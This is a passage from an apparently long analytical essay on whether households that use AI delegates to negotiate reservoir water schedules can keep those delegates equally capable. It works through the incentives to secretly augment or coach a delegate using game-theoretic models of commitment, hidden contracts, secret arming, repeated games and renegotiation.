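Extra information is useful only if the delegate can act on it. Cosentino and colleagues found that agents that knew the other side's priorities did no better, but simpler clues can help. In the five-buyer market, the highest opening bid came from the richest buyer 64% of the time. GPT-5.1 without reasoning usually contacted only one buyer in this market. It made 69% of its deals with the richest buyer, up from 43% in the earlier market, where opening bids carried little information. Other conditions also changed, so the clues may not explain the whole improvement.

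Information can also make other methods more effective. Liu, Wang and colleagues found that their imitation of the opponent got better at picking the best draft as records of that opponent accumulated. A neighbour's old transcripts might help an ordinary delegate only slightly but be quite useful to one that simulates its opponents.

Tools can take over part of a delegate's work. Liu, Chen and colleagues describe earlier systems in which a separate program calculated the offers and the language model put them into words. In the valley, a program that predicts how each release schedule affects every household might be even more valuable. It would probably help the orchard owner find schedules that are better for everybody, as well as schedules that favour her.

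A principal can also get advice from a stronger model while the agreed delegate negotiates. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes between AI systems that advise a negotiator, coach one, or negotiate as delegates. If the rules let the orchard owner send her delegate messages during the weekend, a stronger model could suggest every offer, and this might help her almost as much as replacing the delegate. There is less evidence on the effect of such advice than on the effect of replacing the model. *Choose Your Agent* criticises earlier studies of autonomous negotiation for setting aside how much control the user keeps.

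### Costs and traces compared

| Method | What changes | Main cost | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better instructions | The delegate's brief | Time and skill in writing | Changed text |
| Fine-tuning | The model's weights | Tens of thousands of practice negotiations and a well-designed reward | Changed weights |
| Opponent simulation | The work done before each offer | About 11 to 29 times as many tokens, every time | Longer computation and calls to a second model |
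| Information and tools | What the delegate knows or can use | Depends on the source | Extra text or records of tool use |
| Outside advice | The principal's own decisions and messages | Use of another model | None in the delegate itself |

Fine-tuning produces the largest measured gains and is the only method that alters the model. If someone can reliably confirm that a delegate has the agreed weights, that check would rule out fine-tuning but would not detect the other methods. Text is the hardest evidence to interpret, because every delegate must receive some from its principal, and an inspector who reads all of it may still not know whether anyone has cheated.

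### When a brief becomes coaching

According to *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a person who delegates a negotiation hands over private information, a stake in the outcome, and the authority to make commitments. A household has to supply private information to be represented. The orchard owner might write, "My trees need most of their water in June, and I would give up some in July to get it," which is faithful representation. In the same document, she might add, "Open by asking for twice what you expect, and concede slowly," which is coaching and strengthens the delegate.

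One rough test is whether a sentence would be equally useful to any other household. The advice about opening offers would be, but the facts about her trees would not. But suppose she writes, perhaps truthfully, that she is stubborn and would rather lose water than be pushed around. By Jarrett and colleagues' standard, a stand-in should get the same payoffs as the person would have got, so her delegate should be stubborn too, and it will then press as hard as if she had coached it.

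Whether what a delegate is told is true doesn't settle the matter, and an outsider often can't check it. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, patience affected the division more than the choice of model did. If the orchard owner really can wait for an agreement, her delegate should know. But if she tells it she can wait when she can't, it will believe her and bluff without knowing it.

The orchard owner could gain just as much by lying about her fallback. In the earlier example with the vegetable grower, drilling a well raised her result from 65 to 75. If she only tells her delegate that she has a well, and the grower's delegate believes it, she still finishes with 75. She takes 10 from the grower, slightly more than the 9 she would have gained by secretly improving her delegate, and keeping the delegates equally capable does nothing to prevent it.

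AI help with writing briefs further blurs the line between making a delegate more faithful and making it stronger. A household that writes a clumsy brief may get less than its wishes warrant, and help with the writing would make its delegate more faithful. But the same AI could easily add a few lines on tactics.

### What a workable baseline would specify

The households would need to name an exact version of the model and forbid further training. They would need shared bargaining instructions that no principal could change, on matters such as opening offers, concessions, bluffing and when to walk away. They would also have to list the permitted tools and records and give everyone the same access to them.

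The computing budget should count all the tokens a delegate uses, including unsent drafts and calls to other models. A time limit would be a poor substitute because a delegate can run many simulations at once. The rules should also specify whether rehearsals before the weekend count towards the budget, and whether principals may contact their delegates once the talks begin. *Project Deal* allowed no intervention during trading, a rule that at least prevents a stronger model from dictating each offer.

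Private wishes need to be handled separately, either through a standard form with fields for the value of water in each month, the household's fallback and any firm limits, or by a common interviewer who questions everyone in the same way. An interview would probably reduce the advantage of people who write good prompts, though some would still answer more skilfully than others. A form leaves less room for tactics, and a stricter form makes the delegates more equal. But it also leaves less room for unusual wishes, such as those of a household that cares about the trout only in years when the heron nests, so some delegates would represent their principals less faithfully.

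The orchard owner can still ask a stronger model how to fill in even a strict form, though the form can limit how much difference the answer makes.

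## The incentive to defect in a single negotiation

Even a strict form leaves the orchard owner some room to cheat, and whether she will want to depends on how the gain compares with the cost. A new example with round numbers makes the comparison easier. She and the vegetable grower have a surplus of 100 to divide, and equally capable delegates split it evenly. If only one side augments, it takes *g* = 10 from the other, and the augmentation costs *k* = 2. If both augment, their advantages cancel out and each has spent 2 for nothing. The orchard owner's payoff comes first in each cell:

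| | Grower keeps to the baseline | Grower augments |
|---|---|---|
| **Orchard owner keeps to the baseline** | 50, 50 | 40, 58 |
| **Orchard owner augments** | 58, 40 | 48, 48 |

If the grower is honest, augmenting raises the orchard owner's payoff from 50 to 58. If the grower has cheated, it raises her payoff from 40 to 48. She gains 8 either way, so augmenting is her dominant strategy, meaning that it does better whatever the other side does. The two comparisons in general form are:

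50 + *g* − *k* > 50 and 50 − *k* > 50 − *g*

Both are true exactly when *g* is larger than *k*. The grower is in the same position, so without checks both sides augment, and each ends up with 2 less than it would have had under parity.

This is a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of game in which promises had almost no effect in Charness's experiment. Trust doesn't remove the incentive to cheat either, because an orchard owner who is certain that the grower is honest still gains 8 by cheating.

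Researchers disagree in a similar way about whether human intermediaries, such as estate agents and sports agents, are worth the money. According to *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* (2022), some think the agents' expertise is very valuable, while others think the advantage disappears once everyone has hired an agent, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

The costs need not be equal. If the grower knows little about software and would have to spend 12 to augment, the grower stays honest and ends up with 40, while the orchard owner cheats and ends up with 58. Parity fails as soon as one party can augment for less than the gain, and among three hundred households someone very likely can.

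Real advantages also don't cancel out as neatly as in the table. In Liang and Xu's supply contracts, a seller gained $154 by switching to the stronger model if the buyer hadn't switched, and $246 if the buyer had. A buyer gained $169 by switching if the seller hadn't, but only $45 if the seller had. So before any costs, each party gained by switching whatever the other did, although the $45 is small enough that some of it could be due to chance. When both switched, only the buyer ended up worse off, so only the buyer has a reason to want the old baseline back.

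### When a higher baseline is better

Stronger delegates may also find better agreements. Let *h* be the extra amount that each side gains from this when both augment, so that each finishes with 50 + *h* − *k*. Both do better by raising the baseline whenever *h* exceeds *k*. If *h* is 5 and *k* is 2, each gets 53, which is 3 more than under the old baseline. If *h* is only 1, each gets 49, so both do better by keeping the old baseline.

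Enforcement is therefore most useful when *h* < *k* < *g*. A party that cheats alone then gains more than the cost, but if all the parties cheat, the cost exceeds anything they gain.

Raising the baseline openly may also be cheaper than augmenting in secret. Three hundred households that each train a delegate privately pay for training three hundred times, but they would pay only once if they agreed to adopt one trained model. An improvement that would be wasteful if households competed in secret could easily be worthwhile as a joint purchase, as long as they can agree on how to compensate anyone who loses from it.

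The temptation to defect returns each time the parties raise the baseline, because the next improvement has its own *g*, *k* and *h*. A household that has just voted for a better model can still rehearse with it in private. The parties could keep raising the baseline until another improvement would not make the agreements better by enough to justify its cost. They would then have reason to defend that baseline, but a party that secretly exceeded it alone might still gain.

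If *k* is larger than *g*, parity is an equilibrium, though not necessarily the best one. Suppose augmentation costs 12, a lone augmenter takes 10 from the other side, and joint augmentation adds 15 to each side. A lone augmenter finishes with 48 instead of 50, so neither side gains by cheating while the other keeps to the baseline. If both augment, each gets 53, and a side that went back alone would get only 40. The parties only need to move together, so an open vote would probably be enough.

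### Commitment and skill

The 10 in the table comes from skill. A delegate can also get more without bargaining any better, if its principal has restricted what it can accept. Suppose the orchard owner instructs her delegate to accept nothing below 70. If the grower's delegate believes that this instruction is binding, its choice is between 30 and nothing, so it should take 30.

If the grower's delegate doesn't know about the instruction, it will probably hold out for 50. The orchard owner's delegate will refuse, and neither side will gain anything. Let *p* be the probability that the grower's delegate learns of the instruction in time. The orchard owner can then expect 70*p*, compared with 50 if she gives no such instruction, so the commitment is worth making only if *p* is above five-sevenths, or about 71%. A more skilled delegate, however, gets a better deal by making better offers, even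 if nobody on the other side knows why.

*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) credits the economist Thomas Schelling with first explaining, in 1956, how people can benefit from being able to limit their own choices. Using a delegate is one way to do this. If the orchard owner bargained for herself and the grower's last offer gave her 40, she would rather take it than get nothing. The grower would know that, so her threat to walk away would not be credible. A delegate with no authority to accept 40 would walk away.

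Public contracts make this kind of commitment powerful. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1990) showed in *Observable Contracts* that when players send agents whose contracts everyone knows, every Pareto optimal outcome can become the only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if it doesn't rest on threats that a player wouldn't carry out. Their example is two competing firms that choose how much to produce.

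When two parties divide a fixed surplus of 100, every division that uses all of it is Pareto optimal, including 50–50 and 99–1. Visible contracts could therefore support an even split or a very uneven one. Sending delegates may not even benefit the principals. *Opacity in Bargaining over Public Good Provision* (Lamprecht and Thum, 2022) reviews research on negotiations in which principals choose agents who value an environmental good less than the principals do. In one of those models, by Segendorff, at least one principal always ends up worse off than if both had represented themselves.

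### When nobody can see the contract

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) uses a simple game to show the effect of secrecy. A proposer makes either a low offer, which gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, or a high offer, which reverses those amounts. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays for herself will accept $1 because it is better than nothing, so the proposer makes the low offer.

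The responder can instead hire an agent. Under a "tough" contract, she pays the agent for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. Under a "weak" contract, she pays the agent for accepting either. If the proposer can read the tough contract, the high offer is the proposer's best choice because the agent will refuse the low one. The responder then gets $5 minus the cost of hiring, so hiring is worthwhile if it costs less than $4.

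Now suppose the proposer can see the agent but not the contract. If the contract is tough with probability *q*, a low offer earns the proposer $5 × (1 − *q*) on average, while a high offer always earns $1. The high offer is better only when *q* is above four-fifths. This gives two types of equilibrium. If the proposer expects a tough contract, the responder hires a tough agent and gets the high offer. If the proposer thinks there is at least a one-in-five chance of a weak contract, low offers remain likely, and the responder doesn't hire anyone.

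Michael Katz argued in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that secret contracts cannot serve as commitments, in the sense that a game has the same possible Nash equilibrium outcomes whether principals play it themselves or send agents with secret contracts. A principal who rewrites a secret contract can't change the other side's behaviour, because the other side doesn't see the change. She may as well have her agent respond in the way that suits her best, as she would have done herself.

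The dollar example is consistent with this, because a high offer that the responder accepts is already a Nash equilibrium without agents. That equilibrium depends on her threat to refuse $1, which she would not carry out. A hidden contract can make an existing threat more believable, but it doesn't add a new outcome.

Katz's result also requires everyone to know that some contract solves the usual problems between principals and agents, and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He expected these conditions to fail in most cases. He argues in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that when they do, terms a principal wrote only to motivate an agent or to share risk may commit the agent as a side effect.

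An AI delegate doesn't need wages, so its contract has no wage terms, but its training might have a similar effect. If everyone knows that a model tends to hold out for a high price when it sells, its principal may have some leverage even though nobody can see her instructions. The choice of a common model in a parity arrangement could therefore favour some roles over others.

Koçkesen and Ok think that hidden contracts often still work as commitments, because hiring an agent is evidence of what the contract says. A responder with a weak contract would get $1 minus the cost of the agent, which is less than she would get by playing for herself. A proposer who unexpectedly meets an agent should therefore conclude that the contract is tough and make the high offer. Koçkesen and Ok prove a more general version for games in which one side can delegate, hiring is cheap enough, and the principal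 and agent do not renegotiate once play begins.

This argument is much weaker in the valley. Every household has a delegate because nobody has time to bargain in person, so the grower can't infer anything about the orchard owner's instructions from her sending one. Koçkesen's *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* later extended the analysis to games in which both sides can sign contracts. But the basic theorem shows only that a wide range of outcomes becomes possible, so a principal can't use it to work out which of them her opponent expects.

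*Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) also describes situations in which hidden delegation is beneficial. The benefit depends on how likely the other side is to observe the contract, whether the parties may meet again, and whether the principal gives the agent incentives or instructions. For example, the minimum demand of 70 would be a bad idea with a 60% chance of discovery but a good one with an 80% chance.

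### Commitments that principals can take back

A hard instruction is less credible if the principal can change it during the talks. When the grower's final offer gives the orchard owner 40, she would like to tell her delegate to accept it despite the minimum. If she can do that, the grower has little reason to take the minimum seriously.

*Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2008) shows that the commitment can survive if the principal doesn't know what the other side has offered. In the paper's example, a low offer is worth 1 to the responder's side and a high offer is worth 2. The agent keeps the value of any offer it accepts, but owes its principal 2 if it accepts and 0.5 if it refuses. It refuses a low offer because it would lose 1 by accepting and only 0.5 by refusing. It accepts a high offer because it then breaks even instead of losing 0.5.

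An agent that receives a low offer would like to renegotiate its contract, and its principal would benefit too, because 1 is better than nothing. But she can't check the offer. The agent might have received the high one and be trying to keep part of it, so she rejects any new contract that pays her less than 2. The proposer can foresee this and makes the high offer. If the principal could see the offers, she would agree to the change, and the low offer would succeed.

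A commitment can still fail when the principal can't see the other side's move. Gerratana and Koçkesen describe another game, which looks very similar, in which the commitment fails because the agent can always propose a change that its principal will accept.

A parity arrangement that banned contact during the talks, to keep out advice from stronger models, would also prevent the orchard owner from withdrawing a minimum of 70 when the talks were about to fail. The ban would therefore make hard instructions more credible if the other side could see them, but more dangerous if it couldn't.

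### How people respond to hidden instructions

The theory leaves open what one negotiator will believe about a delegate's contract that the other keeps secret. *Strategic Delegation* (Fershtman and Gneezy, 2001) tested this with an ultimatum game, in which a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a responder. When the responder used a delegate whose contract the proposer couldn't see, the responder's share fell. Proposers expected the delegate to be more willing than the responder to accept a tough offer.

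That is the opposite of the inference Koçkesen and Ok consider reasonable. It suggests that a secret minimum could hurt the side that sets it, because the other side may assume the delegate is soft, make a low offer, and meet an unexpected refusal.

The proposer's share, by contrast, rose when the proposer used a delegate, whether delegation was compulsory or optional. A proposer in this game moves first and doesn't need a commitment, so the gain must have come from something else. Fershtman and Gneezy treat it as another reason people delegate. The experiment used simple offers, so it doesn't test the skill that a better language model might bring to a long negotiation.

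There is also evidence that hard limits cause talks to fail. *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game* summarises an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which people who bargained face to face failed to agree 6% of the time. When one side could instruct an agent once before the talks, failures rose to about 15%, mainly because of the limits that principals set. Whether the agents earned a fixed fee or a commission made little difference, because principals set tighter limits when they trusted the agent's incentives less.

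The 2022 experiment varied the power of the proposer's agent. Some proposers dictated the offer, some only suggested one, and others set an upper or lower bound. Responders knew which arrangement applied but not what the proposer had asked for. The lowest offers they would accept were statistically similar in all four arrangements. With about 40 recruits in each version, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it showed no sign that responders accepted less merely because they knew the agent might have a limit.

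These were mostly short games between people. Delegates that exchange offers for a whole weekend can learn from each other's refusals, so a secret minimum may become apparent before the talks end. The other side would still have to distinguish a delegate that can't accept less from one that is bluffing, since a delegate that is free to accept 50 has an incentive to claim that it has no authority to go below 70.

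Training can also blur the difference between commitment and skill. Liu, Chen and colleagues' trained buyer owed some of its advantage to stubbornness that training had built into its weights. Secrecy removes most of the value of an explicit commitment, but a stubborn delegate can still gain something because its offers reveal its stubbornness.

### What happens if principals publish their instructions

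Publishing every delegate's instructions would make some forms of coaching easier to find. It would also let the grower's delegate read the orchard owner's instruction to "accept nothing below 70" and know that she meant it. If the owner published first, the grower's best reply would be to settle for 30. The owner would then gain 20, twice what she gained from secret skill, without making her delegate any more capable.

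If both sides published a minimum of 70 at the same time, they would need 140 to satisfy both but have only 100. Letting principals publish whenever they like therefore rewards whoever publishes first, while simultaneous publication can cause negotiations between two ambitious principals to fail. The valley could avoid the problem with a rule about minimum demands, such as requiring a delegate to accept any final offer that is better than its household's fallback. The households would then have to verify the fallbacks, since a false fallback would have the same effect as a false minimum.

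Visible commitments can also benefit everyone. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* argues that computer systems could become much better than people at showing one another their internal workings and at making sophisticated conditional commitments, which could lead to more efficient agreements. A delegate might promise to reveal its household's true needs if the other delegate does the same. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's result partly supports this hope, because it includes the efficient outcomes that both sides prefer to no agreement. But the same abilities would also let one delegate prove that it cannot accept less than 70.

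### Secret preparation before bargaining

States face a related problem when they can arm in secret before they negotiate. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, studied models in which two states start with no private information and invest in military capacity before negotiating in a crisis. If the talks fail, they go to war, and the result depends on how much each invested. In a large class of such models, each state has a reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

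*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) shows the reason in a simpler model. A challenger secretly decides whether to arm. A leader then offers to divide a prize, and the challenger either accepts or fights. Fighting destroys part of the prize, and an armed challenger gets more from fighting than an unarmed one.

With invented numbers, let the prize be 100 and the cost of arming 2. If they fight, an unarmed challenger gets 20 and the leader 60. An armed challenger gets 30 and the leader 40. Neither of the two obvious plans is stable:

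- If the leader felt sure that the challenger was unarmed, the leader would offer 20. The challenger could then arm, refuse, fight for 30, and have 28 after paying for the weapons.
- If the leader felt sure that the challenger was armed, the leader would offer 30. The challenger could then save the 2 and accept the same offer without weapons.

In equilibrium, the challenger has a 25% chance of arming, and the leader has an 80% chance of offering 30 and a 20% chance of offering 20. The leader expects 70 from either offer. The challenger always accepts 30, which leaves the leader 70. An unarmed challenger also accepts 20, which leaves the leader 80, but an armed one goes to war, which is worth 40 to the leader. The challenger expects 28 whether or not it arms. The chance of war is 5% (25% × 20%).

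This only requires the leader to remain uncertain, so the states don't have to choose at random. Meirowitz and colleagues point out that the probabilities can also represent small differences in the parties' payoffs that their opponents can't observe.

Making weapons more expensive can make war more likely. If arming costs 4 in the example, the challenger still arms 25% of the time, because at that probability the leader does equally well with either offer. But the leader now makes the low offer 40% of the time, so the risk of war doubles to 10%. Arming stops altogether only when it costs more than 10, the difference between fighting with and without weapons. Meirowitz and colleagues likewise find that increasing the cost of arming makes destructive wars more likely.

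The incentive to defect depends heavily on whether the other side can see the investment. Debs and Monteiro (2013) found in *Known Unknowns* that peace prevails when military investments are perfectly transparent, because the threat of a preventive war deters any large shift in power. If an investment can escape detection, a state may be tempted to arm and present its rivals with a fait accompli. Rivals who expect this may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming, and the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely they are to attack a state that isn't. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

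A household in the valley that suspects its neighbour's delegate of being augmented could refuse to negotiate with it, and both households would then fall back on the default release schedule. As in Debs and Monteiro's argument, an honest household could suffer because it couldn't prove that it hadn't cheated.

### Why skill is not quite like arms

Weapons change the disagreement point, because an armed state does better when talks fail, whereas a more skilful delegate mainly changes how the parties divide the surplus if they agree. If talks between the orchard owner and the grower break down, they get the same default schedule whether or not she has augmented her delegate.

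In the arming model, the challenger's best choice depends on what the leader believes, which sustains the uncertainty. In the payoff table, by contrast, the orchard owner gains 8 by augmenting, no matter what the grower believes or does. Both sides augment and can work out that the other has done so, and they still reach an agreement. When *g* > *k*, we should therefore expect wasted effort, but that condition alone is no reason to expect the talks to fail.

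The arming model fits better when secret preparation improves a household's fallback. Suppose the orchard owner secretly drills her well. The grower's delegate may then offer an amount that she would have accepted before but will now refuse. Drilling openly would normally strengthen her position, so she has an incentive to hide the well only if the grower might otherwise respond with a lower offer or retaliation.

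The model is also relevant to delegates that gain by holding out. A delegate that can't accept less than 70 behaves as if its fallback were 70, even though its principal would get nothing without a deal. If the grower's delegate can't tell whether it faces such a delegate or an ordinary one, it has the leader's problem of choosing between a generous offer and a risky one.

### The advantage of being unpredictable

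A principal may even gain from a delegate that is neither more skilful nor tougher on average. Lamprecht and Thum studied this possibility in bargaining over a public good, such as a climate project that benefits two countries. One country can build the project more cheaply, and the other makes it a take-it-or-leave-it offer of a payment for a project of a given size. If the first country bargains for itself, the project has the efficient size, but the other country keeps the whole gain from the agreement.

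The country that receives the offer can instead appoint a delegate whose political views nobody knows. The delegate is equally likely to find each unit of the project politically harmful or beneficial, and the two effects cancel out on average. A cautious offer would satisfy either type of delegate. A risky offer would pay less, but only a delegate who liked the project would accept it.

Uncertainty about what a delegate will accept can help its side. Suppose the surplus is 100, and the responder's delegate is equally likely to insist that its side receive at least 20 or to agree even if its side has to pay 20. The proposer can offer 20 and keep 80 for certain, or demand a payment of 20 and have an even chance of getting 120, which is worth 60 on average. The proposer does better by offering 20, so the responder gets 20 where it would otherwise have received nothing. But if both figures were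 40, the proposer would take the risk, because the cautious offer would leave it with 60 and the risky one would be worth 70 on average.

In Lamprecht and Thum's model, the parties always reach an agreement in equilibrium, but the project is smaller than it should be. The proposer has to compensate a possibly reluctant delegate for each unit of the project, so it proposes fewer units. In an earlier model by Konrad and Thum, where the parties divided a fixed amount, the talks could fail in some equilibria.

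As in the climate project, the households setting the valley's release schedule decide how much to do together as well as who pays. If the orchard owner's wishes about flood protection were hard to predict, other households might offer her better terms and settle for less protection than they would all have wanted. Making delegates equally capable does nothing to prevent this.

A delegate's unpredictability gives an advantage only if the other parties know about it. In the model, everyone knows how much the delegate's preferences may vary, but nobody knows what they are. An orchard owner who secretly added a random element to her delegate's instructions would not make anyone more cautious. If the households had to publish their complete instructions, including the result of any random choice, she would lose this advantage but could still publish a minimum of 70.

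## Repeated dealings, coalitions and retaliation

The valley's households will bargain over the reservoir again next season. A household that strengthens its delegate now may lose later if the others respond by abandoning parity, and the threat of that loss can outweigh the immediate gain.

### What it takes for the threat to work

Suppose the orchard owner and the grower play the game in the payoff table every season with no fixed end, and each always learns afterwards whether the other cheated. Both follow the grim strategy, a standard example in the textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games*. They stay at the baseline until one of them augments, and then both augment forever.

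If the orchard owner cheats, she gets 58 instead of 50 this season but only 48 in every later one, so she gains 8 now and loses 2 a season afterwards. How much the later losses matter depends on her *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight she gives to next season's payoffs compared with this season's. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next season is worth 9 to her now. The factor reflects her impatience and also the chance that there will be no next season for her, perhaps because she sells the orchard. A loss of *k* in every future season is worth *k*δ/(1 − δ) today, so she stays honest if

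*g* − *k* ≤ *k*δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (*g* − *k*)/*g*

With *g* = 10 and *k* = 2, δ must be at least 0.8. Neighbours who meet every year could well be that patient. If they met only every five years, a yearly factor of 0.9 would fall to 0.59 from one meeting to the next, and the threat would fail.

Discovery is rarely certain, though. Let *q* be the chance that the grower discovers the cheating in any one season. The orchard owner still gains *g* − *k* at once, but now she expects to lose only *q* times as much later. She stays honest if

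*q* ≥ (*g* − *k*)(1 − δ)/(*k*δ)

At a δ of 0.9, this is 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The threshold is the same whether she plans to cheat once or to continue until the grower finds out. The cost of augmenting makes a large difference:

| Cost of augmenting (*k*) | Lowest δ if discovery is certain | Lowest chance of discovery if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 11% |
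| 8 | 0.2 | 3% |

Cheap augmentation makes parity harder to keep because it raises the profit from cheating and weakens the punishment, which is only that both sides pay *k* every season for no gain. If *k* were 0.5, households with a δ of 0.9 couldn't sustain parity even if they discovered every breach.

The punishment is milder still if stronger delegates find better agreements. If strengthening both delegates adds 1 to each side's payoff, each side loses only 1 a season when parity ends, and the lowest δ at which parity can hold rises from 0.8 to 0.89.

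The calculation also assumes that the orchard owner must pay *k* every season. If she pays only once, as with fine-tuning, and the improvement lasts, she loses nothing when the grower catches up, since they return to an even split. She has already made her profit of 8, so the threat doesn't deter her, however patient she is. The threat deters one-off improvements only if they go out of date so quickly that she has to keep buying new ones.

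### When honest households are punished for bad luck

The households would seldom have proof of cheating. More often they would see a suspicious result, and such results also occur when everyone is honest. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies the same problem among firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not what the others produce. The price falls if a firm overproduces, but also if demand is weak.

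In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, every firm returns to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then restricts its output again. A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes such a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and a long enough price war, no firm gains by cheating.

The price wars still happen, because demand is sometimes low. Each firm can work out that its rivals have kept to the agreement, but the firms punish one another anyway. If they ignored low prices whenever they believed their rivals had complied, each firm could safely overproduce, and they would stop complying.

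Green and Porter think American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their assumptions well, and they illustrate the model with numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry. In their example, each normal week carries a 2.5% chance that the price sets off a price war, which lasts ten weeks. Price wars therefore start about once a year even if no one cheats.

False alarms also weaken the deterrent. Suppose the orchard owner and the grower abandon parity for good after any suspicious result, and let *f* be the chance that an honest season looks suspicious. A season with cheating must then look suspicious with a probability of at least

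*f* + (*g* − *k*)(1 − δ(1 − *f*))/(*k*δ)

At a δ of 0.9, false alarms in 5% of seasons raise the necessary detection rate from 44% to 69%, because a household has less reason to protect an arrangement that will probably collapse anyway. False alarms in 10% of seasons raise it to 94%, and above about 11%, even perfect detection isn't enough. A household judging from a single result would detect violations much less often than these rates require if bargaining outcomes vary as much as they did in Liang and Xu's supply contracts.

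False alarms are more likely in a larger group. If each of three hundred honest households had a 1% chance of looking suspicious in a given season, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%, so an agreement that ended at the first alarm would be unlikely to last a year.

The obvious remedy is to punish only the suspected household, but this requires knowing which household to suspect and being able to punish it alone. The firms in Green and Porter's model can't single out one firm, because they all sell the same product at the same price. The valley's households could punish one household in separate two-party bargains, but not through the reservoir, which has a single release schedule for everyone.

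People seem to prefer limited retaliation to permanent breakdown. *It's Payback time* reanalyses an experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues in which subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the computer sometimes changed the move they had chosen. Many subjects appeared to play something like tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. The reanalysis attributes most of this behaviour to a similar strategy called Payback, which can be an equilibrium, unlike tit-for-tat. Short retaliation does less damage after a false alarm but is also a weaker deterrent.

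### Why a victim may prefer to forgive

The households could threaten a much harsher punishment than mutual augmentation. If the orchard owner and the grower agreed to stop bargaining altogether after a breach, each would lose the full 50 every season. With that threat and a δ of 0.9, a 1.8% chance of discovery would in theory be enough to deter them from cheating.

But once the grower discovers the cheating, she can either carry out her threat and lose 50 a season or agree to forget the matter, as the orchard owner will certainly suggest. If both of them expect this, the threat does little to deter cheating. The same is true to a lesser degree of threatening mutual augmentation, which would leave each of them 2 worse off.

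In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) asked which punishments would survive if the players could renegotiate. They call an agreement between two players *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads to a future that both like less than another future the same agreement allows. Permanent mutual augmentation fails this test because both sides would rather return to parity.

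For the prisoner's dilemma, they found a punishment that passes, in which the offender cooperates for a while and the victim defects. In the valley, the orchard owner would return to the baseline for a season while the grower used a stronger delegate, and both would then resume parity. The orchard owner gets 40 that season and the grower gets 58, so the grower has no reason to forgive. If discovery is certain, one such season deters cheating whenever δ is at least 0.8, the same threshold as for permanent breakdown.

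A season of punishment works less well when discovery is uncertain. During that season the orchard owner could secretly augment again and get 48 instead of 40, so the grower has to catch that too. At a δ of 0.9, the chance of discovery must be 89%, twice the 44% needed when the punishment is permanent breakdown. An open payment to the grower would be a more practical punishment, because the grower would know whether it had arrived.

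*A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2019) shows by counterexample that one step in Farrell and Maskin's general proof is wrong, and a corrected proof needs slightly stronger conditions. The result for the prisoner's dilemma is more certain, because Farrell and Maskin acknowledge in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989) that Eric van Damme had reported similar findings for that game, and anyone can check the incentives in the valley example directly.

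The prospect of forgiveness undermines cooperation more in some other games. When two firms compete on price, for instance, Farrell and Maskin find that full collusion survives only if each firm gets almost a third of the profits. Other work is more optimistic. In *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, offers to renegotiate are part of the game, so players can deter one another from proposing forgiveness. The valley could try a rule that any household proposing an amnesty pays for the next round of talks, but neighbours could still propose one privately.

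### A settlement that happens only once

The households might instead settle the reservoir's objective once and let the automated system pursue it for decades. A household that cheated would then face no later negotiations, so the relevant discount factor would be zero and the threat of ending parity wouldn't deter it. The many offers the delegates exchange over the weekend don't count as repeated dealings, because no household receives anything until the talks end.

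A single settlement also increases the temptation to secretly augment a delegate. If the orchard owner's advantage gives her an extra 10 every season from now on, it is worth 100 to her at a δ of 0.9. She still pays only once to augment her delegate, so she gains 98 instead of 8.

A series of negotiations with a known end has a similar weakness. Suppose everyone knows that the tenth season's talks will be the last. Neither side then has later talks to protect, so both secretly strengthen their delegates in the tenth season. Since that will happen whatever they do in the ninth, honesty in the ninth season gains them nothing, and the same reasoning continues back to the first season. This kind of argument, known to game theorists from the Chainstore Paradox, fails if there is no last season.

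The households could ensure that they negotiate again by adopting the objective for only a year or two at a time. They would then lose some of the benefit of a settled schedule, which matters to anyone planting trees, and each renewal would be another chance to cheat. Or they could agree to reopen the settlement if evidence of cheating emerged. The orchard owner would then have to keep her secret for decades instead of a weekend. But by the time the evidence came out, honest households would have dug ditches and planted orchards to suit the existing schedule, and many might prefer to keep it.

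Neighbours depend on each other for more than water. If a household cheated over water, the others might refuse to lend it a tractor at harvest time. Such retaliation can support even a one-time settlement, if the others discover the cheating while the household still needs the tractor.

### When households cheat together

The thresholds so far apply to one household cheating alone. Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, pointed out that an agreement can fail even when no individual gains by breaking it, because a group may find a joint change that benefits all its members. Being a Nash equilibrium is therefore necessary for an agreement to enforce itself, but not sufficient.

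Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, illustrate this with three people who each choose heads or tails. If all three match, the first two players win a penny each from the third. Otherwise they each lose a penny to the third. In one equilibrium, the first two choose heads and the third chooses tails. Neither of the first two can gain by switching alone, but if both switch to tails, they win. The game's other equilibria have the same weakness. For example, when all three toss coins, on average the first two lose half a penny each, but they would break even if they agreed to choose the same side.

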